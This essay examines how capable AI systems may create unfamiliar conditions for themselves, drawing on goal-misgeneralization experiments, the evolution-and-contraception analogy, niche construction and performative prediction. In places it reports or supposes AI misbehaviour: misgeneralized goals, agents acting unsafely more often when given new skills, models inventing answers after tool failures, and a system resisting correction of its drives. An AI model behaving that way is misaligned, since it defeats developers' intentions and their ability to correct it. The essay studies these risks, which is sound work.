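# Self-induced novelty when AI changes its own environment and options

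## The argument that AI will create its own unfamiliar conditions

Self-induced novelty in AI means situations or options that were absent from a system's training and were created by that system or others like it. A trading program creates a small amount of novelty when its trades move the market. An AI that worked out how to synthesise a new material would create more, since it would then face choices about the material that nobody had faced before. This matters for AI safety because developers judge a system mostly by how it behaves in conditions they picked, and a capable system may change those conditions. People usually explain the concern by analogy with humans, whose inherited drives developed in one environment and now operate in another that humans built.

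### What training settles and what it leaves open

A modern AI system's behaviour comes from a procedure that adjusts a huge collection of numbers, not from code that developers write line by line. In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Spencer Greenberg and Nate Soares describe the training stages of a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The model first learns to predict the next word over an enormous body of text. Developers then give it sample answers to imitate, ask people to pick the better of two outputs, and shift the numbers toward the outputs people picked. Where a problem has a checkable answer, as in mathematics, the model writes out long chains of reasoning, and developers reinforce the chains that reach the correct answer. Each stage rewards good outputs, whatever process inside the system produced them.

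The training distribution is the range of situations a system encounters in training and how often each one occurs. Distribution shift is any difference between that and what the system encounters in use. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, give the example of a program that learned to predict car crashes from summer data and then encounters snowy roads. They use a standard division of such shifts into two kinds. The inputs can change, as when the roads look different, which is a change in $P(x)$. The right answer to the same input can also change, as when a speed that was safe in July is dangerous in January, which is a change in $P(y \mid x)$.

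A little algebra shows why a clean training record settles less than it seems to. Write $R(s,a)$ for the score that action $a$ earns in situation $s$, and $P$ for the training distribution. Training pushes up the average score

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\,[R(s, \pi(s))],$$

where $\pi$ is the system's rule for turning situations into actions. Take two rules that agree on every situation in $P$ and disagree somewhere outside it. Their averages are identical, and stay identical however long training runs. From the score alone a developer cannot know which rule the system has learned; that depends on which one the learning procedure reaches more easily. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) spells out the assumption that has to fill the gap: developers reinforce a selected set of good behaviours and hope that the model extends them to the real situations that matter.

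Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed the assumption failing in a simple video game. In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged and jumped competently, but it ran to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. It had learned to go right, a proxy that matched the intended aim throughout training but not afterwards. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which they define as an agent scoring poorly while it still appears to pursue some goal skilfully. They consider this potentially worse than incompetence, since a skilled agent can get much further in pursuing the wrong aim.

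Another of their games comes closer to the human case. The agent earns points only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and it made sense to collect them all. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which gained it nothing.

In the same line of work, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. Shah and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that agents that had seen coins only in the rightmost fifth of a level learned to find them anywhere in it. This result is more telling because the training never covered the full range of the test. Agents can therefore generalize beyond the range of their training, but there is no guarantee that they will and no obvious sign of how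 far.

### Who made the ice cream

Natural selection is the best-known example of a process producing aims that later stopped serving what it selected for. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk, summarises it in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022; alignment is the task of giving an AI the aims its developers intend). Selection favoured apes that ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, since both served reproduction in ancestral conditions. It did not produce apes that reasoned about how to reproduce and acted on the result. When their descendants became able to reason that way, they kept their taste for good food and invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

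*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* (2025), an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why natural selection produced desires for proxies. Linking the taste of sugar to an existing pleasure system was an easy change, while building in a concept of nutrition would have required a brain that could hold one. Sweetness therefore served as a proxy for nutrition, which was itself a proxy for reproductive success, and this worked until people could make ice cream. How closely this resembles AI training is disputed. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, for example, likens gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a model, more to selective breeding than to natural selection.

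In CoinRun, researchers changed the environment by moving the coin, whereas humans created ice cream themselves by breeding cattle, refining sugar and building freezers. Biologists study a milder and much older form of such self-made change, called niche construction. Soares expects the trouble with AI to begin in domains that let a system reshape the world "in the way that humans reshape the world and chimps don't". *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) draws a related contrast: people enter and create worlds with new rules and tools, while developers train and test language agents in a narrow set of fixed worlds, and the agents' performance often collapses when the rules change.

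### The story of Ev

Soares uses "sharp left turn" to mean a moment when an AI's abilities spread to new domains but its good behaviour does not. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Steven Byrnes (2025) revises the evolution comparison. He doubts that evolution is much like AI training, so he replaces it with a designer, a demigod called Ev, who stands for the programmers.

Ev works 100,000 years ago, when human anatomy and intelligence were already roughly what they are today. She wants each human to have high inclusive genetic fitness, meaning roughly that their genes spread well to later generations, including through relatives' children. She gives them a brain that learns over a lifetime and innate drives to steer it, each for a sensible reason: an aversion to pain so that they avoid injury, and a liking for sweet food that rises and falls with their hunger. She runs groups of them in Africa,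 watches them, and adjusts a few settings. Then she leaves and comes back in 2025.

Many of the drives that humans evolved still work. People eat when they are hungry, and they like sex. But they also care, some intensely, about where Jupiter is in the sky. They take Ozempic to suppress hunger and hormonal contraceptives to prevent pregnancy, and a drive for novelty that evolved for exploring the local terrain now keeps them indoors playing video games. Evolution never made people want genetic fitness as such. If it had, they would bid their life savings for the chance to donate sperm. In the environment where these drives were tested, this hardly mattered because the drives produced fit behaviour anyway. It began to matter as people gained the power to transform their own knowledge, technology and society.

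Byrnes then supposes that Ev has done this many times, with wasps, trees and other organisms, checking on each after 5,000 generations, which Byrnes stipulates is too short for appreciable new evolution. Now and then one of them surprises her, usually because of an outside change such as a colder climate or the arrival of another species. Less often, the animals caused the change themselves, as when a species digs holes and gradually alters the soil in its own habitat. Humans also changed their own conditions, but faster and more wildly than anything else Ev made. Byrnes expects that another 100,000 years would shock her even more, because people keep having ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them.

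Machine learning already had a version of this distinction. The snow in the crash-prediction example would have fallen even if nobody had built the program. Krueger and colleagues contrast this kind of change with auto-induced shift, which the algorithm's own behaviour causes. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, distinguishes auto-induced shift from cases like CoinRun, where the algorithm causes neither the original nor the altered conditions.

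Self-induced novelty differs from auto-induced shift. A news feed that drives away its moderate readers and keeps the extreme ones has shifted its own distribution of readers, but nothing is novel if the remaining readers are all of a familiar kind. Novelty includes new options as well as new inputs. A person who gets a freezer has the same milk and sugar as before but can do something new with them.

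The story supports a claim about surprise. Byrnes doesn't say whether Ev should be pleased or appalled, because she is fictional and any of several purposes would have led her to the same design. (Whether humans have really abandoned the purpose is a separate dispute.) In the story, Ev is also away for the whole 100,000 years, which no AI developer has to be.

### The argument in four premises

Without the demigod, the argument runs like this:

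1. A sufficiently capable system changes its surroundings and the options open to it.
2. Some of the resulting situations and options could not have been in its training.
3. How the system behaves there depends on how its learned aims extend to cases that training never settled.
4. Developers cannot check that extension beforehand.

If all four hold, good conduct in training gives developers no assurance that the system will behave well in the world it helps to make. This conclusion is much weaker than "the system will do harm", though the two are easy to confuse.

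Premise 1 is empirical, and its weak form is hardly controversial. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, treats distribution shift as especially difficult for agents, meaning systems that take actions instead of only answering questions, because their actions can change the environment and feed back on them. The size of this effect is still an open question. It could fall anywhere between that of a news feed, which changes its readers somewhat, and that of humans, who changed most of the land they live on. Researchers can measure it in the output of AI research and in economic data, and the answer can change from year to year.

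Premise 2 is partly a matter of logic, since nobody can put something in the training data that nobody has thought of. But the data doesn't need to include the thing itself if it includes the features that matter. Byrnes raises the objection that Ev was not very intelligent and could have foreseen much of this. For example, a designer who gives an inventive species a taste for sugar might guess that it will invent candy. The reply is that hindsight makes such guesses look easy, and that a system able to invent technology has too many possible actions for anyone to predict which it will choose. Both points seem right. Designers can foresee kinds of novelty without foreseeing the specific instances, and how much this protects against failure depends on how well the system generalizes from the examples it was trained on to new instances of the same kind.

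Premise 3 in its bare form is close to a truism, since conduct has to come from somewhere in situations that training didn't cover. People disagree about how well learned aims extend to such situations, and the experiments give some support to each side. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to answer queries with software tools until it was near-perfect in a fixed setting, then changed the setting. In one test, they kept a tool's familiar name but rewrote its description to forbid its use. A model trained on demonstrations for 800 steps scored about 50 percentage points lower than in the unchanged setting. When the researchers mixed their own disturbances into the training material at a ratio of 30%, the drop shrank to about 4 points, and the share of impossible tasks that the model correctly refused rose from 0.2% to 99.6%.

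That is a large improvement, and the disturbances in training were not copies of those in the test. However, the researchers designed them around weaknesses they had already diagnosed. Models trained with rewards produced output that acknowledged a necessary tool had failed, then gave a made-up answer anyway. Lv and colleagues attribute this to rewards designed as if every problem had a solution.

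New options can also change a model's behavior without retraining. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports an experiment that gave five models additional harmless skills. On SafeAgentBench, a safety benchmark, all five got better at their tasks but behaved unsafely more often. For one of them, gpt-oss-20B, task success rose from 61% to 71% and the rate of unsafe action rose from 25% to 46%. Of 151 runs with no detected violation before the model had the skills, 50 contained one afterward. The experimenters supplied the skills, so this counts as an outside change. Still, it shows a step the argument needs, which is that a model's behavior can get worse when its options grow, even if the model itself stays the same.

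In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, Joe Carlsmith takes a more hopeful view of the overall record. He argues that developers have produced dispositions to behave well that carry over fairly well, though imperfectly, to inputs outside training, and that anyone who counts the failures as evidence should count the successes too. He also argues that an AI's motives can be strange and still safe, provided they lead it to reject dangerous options on the inputs it actually meets. Self-induced novelty challenges that condition because the AI's own actions partly determine which inputs it meets.

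Premise 4 is disputed. Soares defends it in the Clearer Thinking interview by comparing two theories about ancient humans, one that they cared about reproduction and the other that they cared about things that happened to go along with it. Both theories predict that cleverer humans in ancestral conditions would have more children, so watching them have children wouldn't show which theory is right. An observer who knew what to look for might have seen people gorging on honeycomb and suspected a sweet tooth, but the divergence between what people wanted and reproduction became obvious only when humans could make more options for themselves. *Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024), which examines how a developer might justify calling a system safe, lists the move from an environment with few options to one with more among the shifts that can change an AI's behaviour after its evaluation.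 To test how an AI behaves when it has a particular option, the tester must provide that option or a convincing imitation of it.

Developers have tools that Ev lacked, such as inspecting a model's internal workings and supervising it as it runs. Byrnes grants that supervision would change the situation considerably, but doubts that tests before release can ever give high confidence. Carlsmith would also restrict the options a system has. This would limit the process in premise 1, so less would depend on premise 4.

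### Novelty, bad conduct and correction

Someone can accept that AI will create novelty without accepting that its behaviour will turn bad, and can accept both while thinking that people will be able to correct the harm. Discussions often conflate these claims, but novelty and bad behaviour can each occur without the other. A collision-warning system that works well changes how people drive and so makes its own predictions false. Krueger and colleagues offer this as a desirable case of auto-induced shift, because the system altered its conditions and fewer cars crashed. In CoinRun, the agent pursued the wrong goal although it had done nothing to alter its environment.

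A review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, lists three questions the book leaves unsettled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system. A reader could accept everything above about sugar and contraception and still be undecided on each of them.

The Ev story rules out correction by keeping Ev away. A developer who stays can notice a fault and retrain the system, much as Lv and colleagues repaired most of the damage in their tool-using model. The outcome then depends on how soon somebody notices and how much the world has changed by the time the new version is ready. It also depends on whether the system regards the fault as a fault. Soares observes that clever humans are eager to have more accurate beliefs but not to swap their enjoyment of good meals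 for calculations about fitness, and Yudkowsky and Soares add that people have no obligation to make the swap. Ev might see contraception as a defect in the product, but the people who use it don't, and they would very likely resist if she came back proposing to fix them.

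## How humans built the environment they now live in

Animals rebuilt their surroundings long before humans did. Beavers flood valleys, earthworms alter the soil they burrow through, and termites raise mounds whose inner temperature stays within a narrow range whatever the weather. Biologists have argued for about forty years over how much this process, called niche construction, matters to evolution. Part of that argument bears on the story of sugar and contraception, because some supporters of the theory think humans are fairly well suited to the modern world.

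### Two pairs of equations

Richard Lewontin, an evolutionary biologist at Harvard, put the idea into mathematical form in 1983. Write $O$ for the state of the organisms and $E$ for the state of their environment. As Fromhage and Houston (2022), in *Biological adaptation in light of the Lewontin–Williams (a)symmetry*, recount, Lewontin first described what he took to be the standard picture:

$$\frac{dO}{dt} = f(O,E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = g(E).$$

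Here the way organisms change depends on what they are already like and on their surroundings. The environment changes by its own laws, so someone who knew $g$ could work out its whole future first and only then ask how the organisms would respond. Lewontin's alternative adds one letter:

$$\frac{dO}{dt} = f(O,E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = g(O,E).$$

Predicting the environment's future now requires predicting what the organisms will do. Outside changes, such as an ice age, belong to the part of $g$ that doesn't depend on $O$, while organisms' effects on their surroundings enter through $O$. Lewontin left both functions unspecified, so the equations can't be used to predict anything until someone defines the functions for a particular case.

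Fromhage and Houston think the first pair misrepresents the standard theory, since Darwin wrote a book about earthworms living in soil that earthworms had shaped. Shen and Feldman (2022), in *Diversity and its causes*, quote Lewontin himself crediting the old separation with the progress of modern biology, although he thought it had since become a barrier.

John Odling-Smee, an Oxford biologist, coined the term "niche construction" in 1988, according to a University of St Andrews guide. *Niche Construction* (Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman, 2003) built a general theory on the idea, in which organisms play two roles in evolution. They carry genes, and they change the conditions that determine which genes spread. The book makes large claims for the second role. *Niche Markets* (Manning and Godfray, 2004) summarizes those claims mostly neutrally but calls the book a work of advocacy.

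The theory's other main idea is ecological inheritance. Offspring inherit their parents' genes and also the surroundings their parents altered, along with the selection pressures those surroundings create. Beaver families, for example, maintain their dams over generations, so a young beaver inherits a pond. A dam can outlast any beaver that worked on it, and while it stands it affects which traits are useful to beavers, including traits unrelated to building. *The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014) describes mathematical models in which these legacies produce time lags. A population may respond late because the altered conditions take generations to build up.

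### From keeping cows to digesting milk

Dairy farming is the usual example of humans changing the environment they evolve in. Babies can digest lactose, the sugar in milk, but only some adults can, because in the rest the enzyme that breaks it down is not active enough. The gene variants that keep the enzyme active are most common in populations with a history of dairying. *Niche Construction, Human Behavior, and the Adaptive-Lag Hypothesis* (Laland and Brown, 2006) uses this case to show how a custom can change a species' genes.

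People learned dairy farming from one another. There are no genes for it, and whether people can digest milk doesn't predict whether they will keep cows. But once a group kept cows, its members grew up with milk as a food for adults. Those who could digest it got nourishment from something that made others ill, and on average they raised slightly more children. The genetic variant that let adults digest milk would have done them little good without a supply of it. The variant spread over many generations, and as more people could drink milk, the group could rely on it more heavily. Holden and Mace compared cultures and found that dairying had spread first and the genes afterwards.

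A simple model shows how slow the genetic step is. Let $p$ be the variant's share of all copies of the gene, and suppose that one copy is enough to digest milk. Let $c = 1-(1-p)^2$ be the share of people with at least one copy. If those people raise $1+s$ children for every one that other people raise, the variant's share in the next generation is

$$p' = \frac{p\,(1+s)}{1+s\,c}.$$

Without dairying, $s$ is zero and the variant's frequency doesn't change. Suppose, for illustration, that dairying raises $s$ to 0.05 and that the variant starts at 1%. It reaches 1.05% after one generation and 50% after about 115 generations, or around 3,000 years. If $s$ is only 0.01, reaching 50% takes about 560 generations. In both cases the variant spreads far more slowly than a person can learn to keep cows, which takes a few seasons.

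In the meantime, the trait people have inherited doesn't match the conditions they now live in, which is called adaptive lag. The lag was mild in this case because an adult who couldn't digest milk could eat something else.

### A new theory or a new label?

Some biologists accept every step of the milk story and still ask what niche construction theory adds to it. Scott-Phillips and colleagues wrote their paper as a collaboration between opponents, with Laland defending the theory and four sceptics criticising it. The sceptics recognise four processes that change how common a gene is: natural selection, random drift, mutation and migration. They say dairying changed the environment, as a shift in climate might have done, and natural selection then changed how common the genes were, so dairying doesn't count as a fifth process. They also object that the definition of niche construction is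 too broad, since it covers everything an organism does to the world, even a corpse changing the chemistry of the soil. By that definition, they argue, biologists have been studying niche construction since Darwin and can hardly have neglected it.

Laland replies that herds and fields respond to the species living among them, whereas a climate doesn't. People also act on what they know, and so push their surroundings into states that chance would never have produced. He adds that biologists working in the standard way long favoured the mistaken view that the genes spread before dairying, and that researchers sympathetic to his approach corrected them. The sceptics answer that a wrong hypothesis within the standard theory does not make the theory wrong. They want to see a successful prediction that the standard theory could not explain. Both sides agree that their accounts of milk now differ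 more in style than in findings.

The sceptics seem to have the stronger argument about evolutionary theory, but the dispute matters little here because nobody in it denies that people changed their diet and that the new diet then changed which genes spread.

A more important disagreement is whether building tends to improve the fit between an organism and its surroundings. Laland thinks it usually does in the short term, because organisms that mostly harmed themselves would not last. The sceptics see no general tendency in either direction. Fromhage and Houston point out that a beaver's skill at building dams is useful where there are streams without dams. If people filled the landscape with dams, the skill would be useless, and selection would start to remove it if it reduced the beavers' fitness at all. Similarly, a cheetah that is fed regularly has no use for its speed. A trait can therefore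 lose its value because the thing it helped to obtain has become abundant. Much the same has happened to the human appetite in places where supermarkets make food plentiful.

### The case that humans fit their world

Laland and Brown think the popular view they call the adaptive-lag hypothesis is mistaken. According to this view, held by some leading evolutionary psychologists, human minds evolved for hunting and gathering in small groups, and technology has since changed the world too quickly for genes to follow. Laland and Brown accept that every species lags somewhat, since selection takes time, but they deny that the human lag is unusually large. They suspect it is smaller than that of other primates.

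People build to suit themselves. A cup fits a human hand and mouth and would be of little use to most other animals. Clothes, fires and air conditioning keep the temperature people feel close to what their bodies can tolerate. This is counteractive niche construction, meaning change that cancels out some other change, and it reduces the pressure on a species to evolve. Earthworms moved from water to land long ago but still have bodies suited to water, because their burrowing alters the soil in ways that let them draw enough water from it. According to *On Reciprocal Causation in the Evolutionary Process*, *Anolis* lizards simply move to warmer spots, which partly spares them from evolving a tolerance for cold.

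People also repair the damage they cause by changing their environment. When they first crowded into towns, they faced measles, smallpox and typhoid, which thrive in dense populations with poor sanitation. Laland and Brown call these "novel self-induced selection pressures" and accept that they caused a real adaptive lag. Drains, sewage works and water treatment later removed much of that lag. Similarly, close reading in childhood exposed genes for short sight that had caused no trouble before, and spectacles then made those genes fairly harmless again.

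When culture fails to solve a problem, genes change, often faster than biologists once supposed. A review of 63 studies by Kingsolver and colleagues found that selection of median strength would shift a trait by one standard deviation in 25 generations, or about 500 years for humans. Kwa-speaking yam farmers in West Africa cut clearings in the forest, where water collected and mosquitoes bred, and malaria spread. The sickle-cell variant, a single copy of which protects against malaria, then became more common among these farmers, but not among other Kwa speakers who farmed differently. Evolutionary psychologists object that complex mental traits depend on many genes working together and can't change so fast. Laland and Brown answer that nobody knows the genetic basis of most of these supposed traits, and that some traits known to have evolved quickly are complex.

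Laland and Brown's main evidence is population growth. The human population grew rapidly only after people left the conditions they had evolved in, and it grew because of farming, medicine and other things most unlike those conditions. If modern behaviour were mostly harmful to reproduction, the population should be falling. They admit exceptions. People crave salt, fat and sugar, which were scarce for their ancestors, and now eat enough of them to become ill. Drug abuse and religious celibacy also count against any claim that human behaviour is always adaptive.

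This is a good argument against the idea that people are helpless in a world they didn't evolve for, but it is only partly reassuring. City dwellers died of typhoid for centuries before anyone built effective sewers, and a population can grow while many of its members are miserable. Barrett and Armstrong (2023), in *Climate change adaptation and the back of the invisible hand*, argue that niche construction by itself is a reason for neither optimism nor pessimism. "Adaptive" is a technical term and does not mean good for the people concerned. Taking revenge may be the best choice for each family in a community where feuding is the custom, although everyone there would be better off without it. More food can support more people, who need more food, and the cycle can speed up without anyone directing it.

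People build their surroundings to suit their preferences. They set thermostats to a comfortable temperature, and shops stock what customers like. For most of human history, comfort and good food went along with having children who survived, so building for one served the other. Where they no longer go together, people still build for what they like, which is why they make ice cream and contraceptive pills.

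The repairs people make also depend on what they regard as a problem. They built sewers to prevent typhoid, but few of them see having two children instead of eight as something to fix. Of the three processes Laland and Brown describe, only genetic change directly tracks reproduction, and it is the slowest.

If capable AI systems built their surroundings as people have, the result would presumably fit the systems' own drives. Whether it also fit their developers' purposes would depend on how closely the drives matched them.

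### Have humans failed natural selection?

Writers on AI disagree about whether human evolution was a failure of alignment. Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, considers it a success. Measured by the number of copies of their genes, humans are more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape species. Cannell regards people's use of condoms as a design detail and thinks only the number of gene copies matters. If intelligence usually led species to stop reproducing, there should be traces of intelligent species that died out this way, and nobody has found any.

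One commenter on the post objects that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not genes that increase the size of the population. A gene might help its carriers have slightly more children than their neighbours, while each copy makes everyone in the species have slightly fewer. It would spread until every individual had it, even if the species died out as a result. A gene with the opposite effects would vanish, although the species would have grown with it. Cannell replies that measuring success by relative frequency has absurd results too, since a gene would score perfectly if it cut a population from a million to ten and all ten carried it. He also argues that selection acts on whole groups and species.

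The commenter is right about how selection mostly works within a species. Cannell's remaining claim is that humans are numerous and have not died out. This is true, but treating that outcome as selection's target after the fact makes it easy to conclude that selection succeeded.

Grace (2024), in *Have we really forsaken natural selection*, uses a broader measure. In the widest sense, natural selection favours whatever continues to exist, including ideas and rocks as well as genes. Humans may well last a very long time and spread to other galaxies, which would be an astonishing result for urges that evolved for life 200,000 years ago. Grace accepts that humans might destroy themselves first.

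Some replies to Grace say this revives the mistaken view that selection works for the good of the group. Another reply, more useful for thinking about AI, is that surviving and spreading help with almost any goal, so doing both does not show that a species shares the aim of whatever produced it. An AI might likewise become very good at surviving without doing anything its developers wanted.

Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, questions whether selection ever had reproduction as its target. If someone breeds moths to be pale, the gene variant for paleness will leave more copies than the variant for darkness (Sotala works through a case in which each copy of one variant leaves 45 copies and each copy of the other leaves 32.5). Those numbers measure how strongly the breeder favours pale moths, but the breeder is selecting for paleness.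 In the wild, the traits that selection favours keep changing. Factory soot gave dark moths an advantage in English cities, and pale moths regained the advantage when the air became cleaner.

On this view, natural selection gave humans a mixture of drives, including desires to have sex, to have children and to look after them, and those drives still work as they always did. In a 2022 study, 78% of the people polled either had children or wanted them. People have also long limited the size of their families. During one period of fieldwork among the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Foragers, for whom a small child is a burden, have generally had fewer children than farmers, who can put children to work.

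A reader of the post replied that nobody had claimed the drives changed, and that the worry is that the same drives now have different effects. Sotala then separated two versions of the evolution argument. In the weaker version, a drive keeps operating regardless of the purpose it originally served, so a trained system may not do what its trainers intended when conditions change. Sotala accepts this but rejects the stronger version, in which human history gives reason to expect a drastic departure. The reader thought the weaker version was enough for the argument. That may be so, but how much anyone should worry depends on the size of the departure.

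Byrnes and Soares stress that few people try to reproduce as much as they can, and recent fertility figures support them. The United Nations' 2024 estimates put world fertility at about 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990. More than half of all countries were below 2.1, roughly the rate that keeps a population steady. The world's population was still the highest ever, at about 8.2 billion, and the United Nations expected it to peak at around 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Much of the remaining growth comes from the large number of people now of childbearing age. Population size therefore partly reflects how many children people had decades ago, which is a weakness in Cannell's measure. Laland and Brown's evidence is also weaker now than in 2006, when they could write that nobody expected human numbers to decline in the foreseeable future.

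Low fertility may not last. Commenters on Cannell's post point out that groups with many children will make up more of later generations, and that inherited traits that lead to large families will spread. Others reply that culture and technology now change much faster than genes, so people may alter the conditions again before selection has much effect.

A couple might have one child and spend on her what could have raised four more. By Sotala's standard nothing has gone wrong, since they wanted a child, had one and are looking after her. By the standard of gene frequency they are doing badly, because they pass on half as many copies of their genes as a couple with two children. Cannell's verdict concerns the species, so one couple doesn't affect it, and Grace's depends on what happens over millions of years. These writers disagree about what natural selection was "for", not about what the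 couple did. As one reply to Grace observes, what selection favored in the past doesn't determine how to extend the idea to new cases.

### What one species can show

Human history proves that drives which once went along with reproduction can partly separate from it in a world people built, but one case can't show how often this happens. The absence of ruins that Cannell cites is little help in estimating this, because no other species is known to have developed advanced technology, so there are no other successes to count either. Cannell also concedes that people could not be here to discuss the question if their own ancestors had stopped reproducing.

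It is also unclear how far the human case applies to a designed system. Sotala argues that developers, unlike natural selection, can keep rewarding the same thing throughout training, so an AI's aims might last better than human ones. But a program that learns a game by playing other learning programs also faces changing demands, because a tactic that works early on stops working once its opponents learn to counter it. Sotala replies that what counts as winning stays the same throughout. Developers also know roughly what they want before they begin, so they don't have to infer an aim from the results. Much of the dispute over what counts as success would therefore not arise, although the system might still learn something other than what they intended.

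Laland and Brown's optimism is about humans, the species doing the building. They acknowledge that human activity has devastated some other species. The golden lion tamarin, a small monkey from Brazil, may dwindle while logging companies profit and people enjoy their wooden houses. The comparison with AI is loose, because developers do much to shape the systems they train, whereas tamarins had no part in shaping human drives. But if AI systems came to do most of the building, people would have to live in the environment those systems made.

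## How a learning system changes the data it later meets

Lewontin's second pair of equations lets organisms alter their environment but doesn't specify how much or in what way. Machine-learning researchers have proved theorems about a narrower version of this loop, with a predictive model in place of the organism and the data that arrives after the model's release in place of the environment. Developers keep fitting new models to that data.

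### Predictions that affect their own outcomes

Suppose a bank predicts that a loan applicant will probably default, and charges a high interest rate to cover the risk. The high rate makes the loan harder to repay, so default becomes more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative because they influence the outcomes they predict.

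Ordinary learning theory assumes that data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model. They write $\theta$ for the model's adjustable numbers and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of cases that arises once people act on its predictions. A loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on a case $z$. Developers who retrain pick the numbers that would have done best on the data the previous model led to. Let $\theta_t$ be the model after $t$ rounds of retraining, and let $L(\varphi \mid \theta)$ be the average loss of a model with numbers $\varphi$ on cases drawn from $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$. The next model is then the one that satisfies

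$$L(\theta_{t+1} \mid \theta_t) = \min_{\varphi} L(\varphi \mid \theta_t).$$

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data its deployment produces gives the same model. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss of any model when each is evaluated on the data its own deployment would produce.

Whether retraining ever settles depends on three quantities. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ says how strongly the world responds: if the model's numbers move by one unit, the distribution moves by at most $\varepsilon$. (The measure of movement is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance by which one would have to shift the data to turn one distribution into the other.) The smoothness $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the data or the model changes. The curvature $\gamma$ says how sharply the loss must rise on either side of its lowest point.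 Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Each round then multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, which is less than one.

A case with a single number shows how this works. Let the model be a guess $\theta$, let the loss be the squared error $(z-\theta)^2$, and let the data centre on $1+\varepsilon\theta$, so that a higher guess pulls the outcomes up. The best guess for a batch of data is its average, which makes the retraining rule $\theta_{t+1} = 1+\varepsilon\theta_t$. For squared error $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are equal, so the threshold is $\varepsilon = 1$. Starting from a guess of 0:

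| Round of retraining | Guess when ε = 0.5 | Guess when ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 5.37 |

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the guess approaches 2, and each round halves the gap. With $\varepsilon = 1.2$, it grows without limit. A stable guess still exists at −5, because $1 + 1.2 \times (-5) = -5$. But each round multiplies the guess's distance from −5 by 1.2, so developers who only kept retraining would never reach it.

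### A stable model and the best model

In this example the stable guess is also the optimal one, but the two usually differ. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature $X$ is either +1 or −1, and the model predicts heads with probability $\tfrac12+\theta X$. The true probability is $\tfrac12+\mu X+\varepsilon\theta X$, so the coin's bias depends on both the feature and the prediction. The stable model has $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal model has $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$.

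When $\mu = 0.2$, $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and $X$ is +1, the stable model predicts heads with a probability of 77%, and heads comes up 77% of the time. The optimal model predicts 90%, but heads then comes up only 80% of the time. Its average squared error is still lower (0.170 against 0.179), because its exaggerated prediction makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. A system that accounts for its own influence can therefore score better by making the world more predictable, even if its probabilities become less accurate.

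When the loss function is strongly curved and the world responds only weakly to the model, the stable and optimal models are close together, so retraining finds a model nearly as good as the best one. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the two can be far apart outside those conditions. In the worst cases researchers have constructed, the stable model has the highest loss of any model.

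### When the world responds in jumps

The condition on $\varepsilon$ requires that a small change in the model produce only a small change in the world. Many institutions don't meet this condition. Public schools in Wisconsin give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and students just below the cutoff graduate noticeably more often than students just above it. A tiny change in a prediction can move a student across the cutoff, so no finite $\varepsilon$ describes the response.

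Retraining can then cycle forever. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, no stable model exists because the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower. A model that predicts 1 produces zeros, so the retrained model predicts 0. That produces ones, and the next model predicts 1 again.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid this problem with two changes. Developers fit each new model to all the data so far instead of just the latest batch, and they end with a mixture, which picks one of their models at random for each prediction. In the circular example, the successive guesses approach one half, which is also the optimal answer. A mixture is stable if no single model would have done better on the data that the mixture led to. Farina and Perdomo prove that a large class of ordinary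 learning methods produces stable mixtures however people respond to the predictions. A similar guarantee holds when the response depends on every model released so far, and when several learners affect the same environment, as when rival navigation apps jointly determine commute times.

The number of releases a method needs also matters, because a large social media platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, give a method that reaches high accuracy with exponentially fewer releases than their earlier method.

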